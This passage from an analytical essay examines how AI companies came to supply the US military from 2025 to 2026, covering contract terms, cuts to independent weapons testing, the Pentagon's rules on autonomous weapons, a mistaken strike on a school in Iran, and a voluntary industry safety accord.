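Google had refused the Pentagon eight years earlier without any such punishment. It was helping Project Maven recognise objects in drone footage. In the spring of 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June the company announced that it would not renew the contract and published a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that broke international norms. The Pentagon turned to Palantir and other contractors.

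Google deleted that list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that a global competition for AI leadership was under way and that democracies should lead it. By December, GenAI.mil had launched with Google's Gemini as its model (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). No government order explains the change, because Hegseth's memo came eleven months later. Citing global competition probably made the decision easier to defend, but Google also had a commercial motive. OpenAI had removed its own ban on military uses in January 2024, and companies willing to do military work were winning contracts.

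OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law or department policy required human control. OpenAI soon added an explicit term against deliberate surveillance of Americans. It said later policy changes would not loosen the terms, because the contract held the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing. Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, told his staff that the accompanying "safety layer" was "safety theater".

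xAI also agreed to supply its Grok models. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano describe plans to put them on both classified and unclassified networks. Outsiders cannot compare what each company accepted, because the full contracts are not public.

At the February meeting Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. This was the weakness in Anthropic's position, because a company that insists on a limit alone loses a customer and changes little about what the customer does. Employees of Google and OpenAI filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, but they signed it in a personal capacity. By November the Pentagon was using models from Google and OpenAI, as well as Grok.

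### Testing at the speed of new models

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and stop using contractors. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The staff approve test plans for major programmes, check the results and report them to Congress. Hegseth said much of their work duplicated what others did and the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The services still test what they buy, but fewer independent staff now check those tests. Hegseth cut the whole office, not just its work on AI, seven months before the January memo, so the AI strategy cannot have been the cause.

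The strategy adds to the remaining work, because Hegseth wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Suppose officers want a language model to read intelligence reports and flag buildings that civilians use, and they want to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. Even if it misses none in the trial, they need to test it on about 3,000 civilian buildings, because a model that misses one in 1,000 would still have a 5 per cent chance of flagging all 3,000. The officers, or preferably Congress, would also have to decide whether one in 1,000 is good enough, which is the kind of question Khlaaf and Myers West do not want companies to answer.

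Each new version of Claude is a newly trained model, so a good result for last month's version does not carry over. But the officers can reuse the same 3,000 buildings, provided the developer has never seen them. The slow part is sending people to establish what each building is now used for. After that, testing the next model might take an afternoon. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, precautions always take time. Here the Pentagon could have both speed and safety if it first paid for good test data, though it would need the sort of experts it has been cutting. An official said the department had recently put a version of Gemini into use within four days of its release. That is reasonable for an office assistant, but four days would not be enough to build such a test from nothing.

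The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in its 2023 directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before forces use them, and the weapons must pass realistic tests. Some supervised defences against incoming missiles are exempt from the review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

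Pentagon officials were right when they told Anthropic that their policies already restricted fully autonomous weapons, but those policies do not ban them. The directive is department policy rather than statute, so Hegseth could rewrite it, though he would have to tell Congress. His Barrier Removal Board might also claim the power to waive parts of it, but there is no public evidence that the board has tried.

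### The school in Iran

An American strike in Iran in February 2026 hit a girls' school that the United States had mistaken for a military target. Hindustan Times reports that more than 100 people died, dozens of them children, and that planning for the strike had involved an AI targeting system. By November, the US government had not released the findings of its investigation.

These facts do not show that AI caused the mistake. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had pointed to outdated intelligence that still listed the building as part of a neighbouring military base. An analyst working without AI could have made the same error. But software that produces targets faster can leave people less time to compare each one with a recent photograph. The public does not know which model the system used, what it displayed, or whether anyone checked. Claude was used in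 the wider campaign, but nobody has shown that it played a part in this strike.

According to Fox News, the military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and says people make the final decisions. If a person approved this strike, it broke neither of Anthropic's restrictions and probably complied with the rule on human judgment. Michael would not discuss the strike in November, but insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level". Human approval protects civilians only if the person approving has accurate information and enough time to question it.

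The strike is also weak evidence about the January memo, which was then seven weeks old. The memo's projects had not yet reached their first deadline, and the targeting system was almost certainly older than the memo. If the government published the investigation, Congress could see whether the fault lay in the data, the software or the approval, each of which would need a different remedy.

### Safeguards that urgency can strengthen

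A government that considers AI vital has good reasons to protect it. The high-security computing facilities that Trump ordered in June 2026 would be hard to justify for an ordinary office product, and so would the 18 months of vetting that Anthropic went through. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model independently before anyone uses it in operations. The NSA's work with Mythos is a safeguard when it leads to repairs in American networks.

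Urgency has also made the Trump administration less hostile to government evaluation. It began with a hands-off approach to the industry, but in August 2026 officials told the largest developers that the government would review their new models. Reviewers would check whether the models could help with biological weapons or break into classified systems or the networks that control nuclear weapons. The review exempts open models, including many Chinese ones, and an executive at one company complained that open models can be just as dangerous. American officials cannot make a Chinese company submit a model before release, though they could test it afterwards and warn people who might download it.

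Most of these measures protect the state against spies, hackers and terrorists, so officials who see AI as a weapon have good reason to want them. The same officials have less reason to want limits on their own use of AI, and Hegseth removed such limits from contracts.

Urgent military programmes have sometimes become more careful about their own equipment, usually after a disaster. The US Navy was building nuclear submarines as fast as it could when the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy then began strictly certifying every part that keeps water out, and it has not lost a certified submarine since. It had a strong interest in keeping its own crews alive. When a targeting system fails, the people who die are more likely to be foreigners, whose deaths put less pressure on the department to change.

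The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the broadest recent attempt to add safeguards without slowing development. Anthropic signed it along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, four days after losing to the Pentagon in court. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding.

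Its value will depend mostly on the auditors. If a company chooses its auditor and keeps the report private, the auditor could find a serious problem and nobody outside would know. A published report would be far more useful, because customers and legislators could act on it. The companies' promises might also have some indirect legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission has penalised firms for breaking public promises about privacy and could try the same with safety. But the audits and promises only concern how the companies run themselves, so a company could pass every audit and still sell the Pentagon a model for any lawful use.
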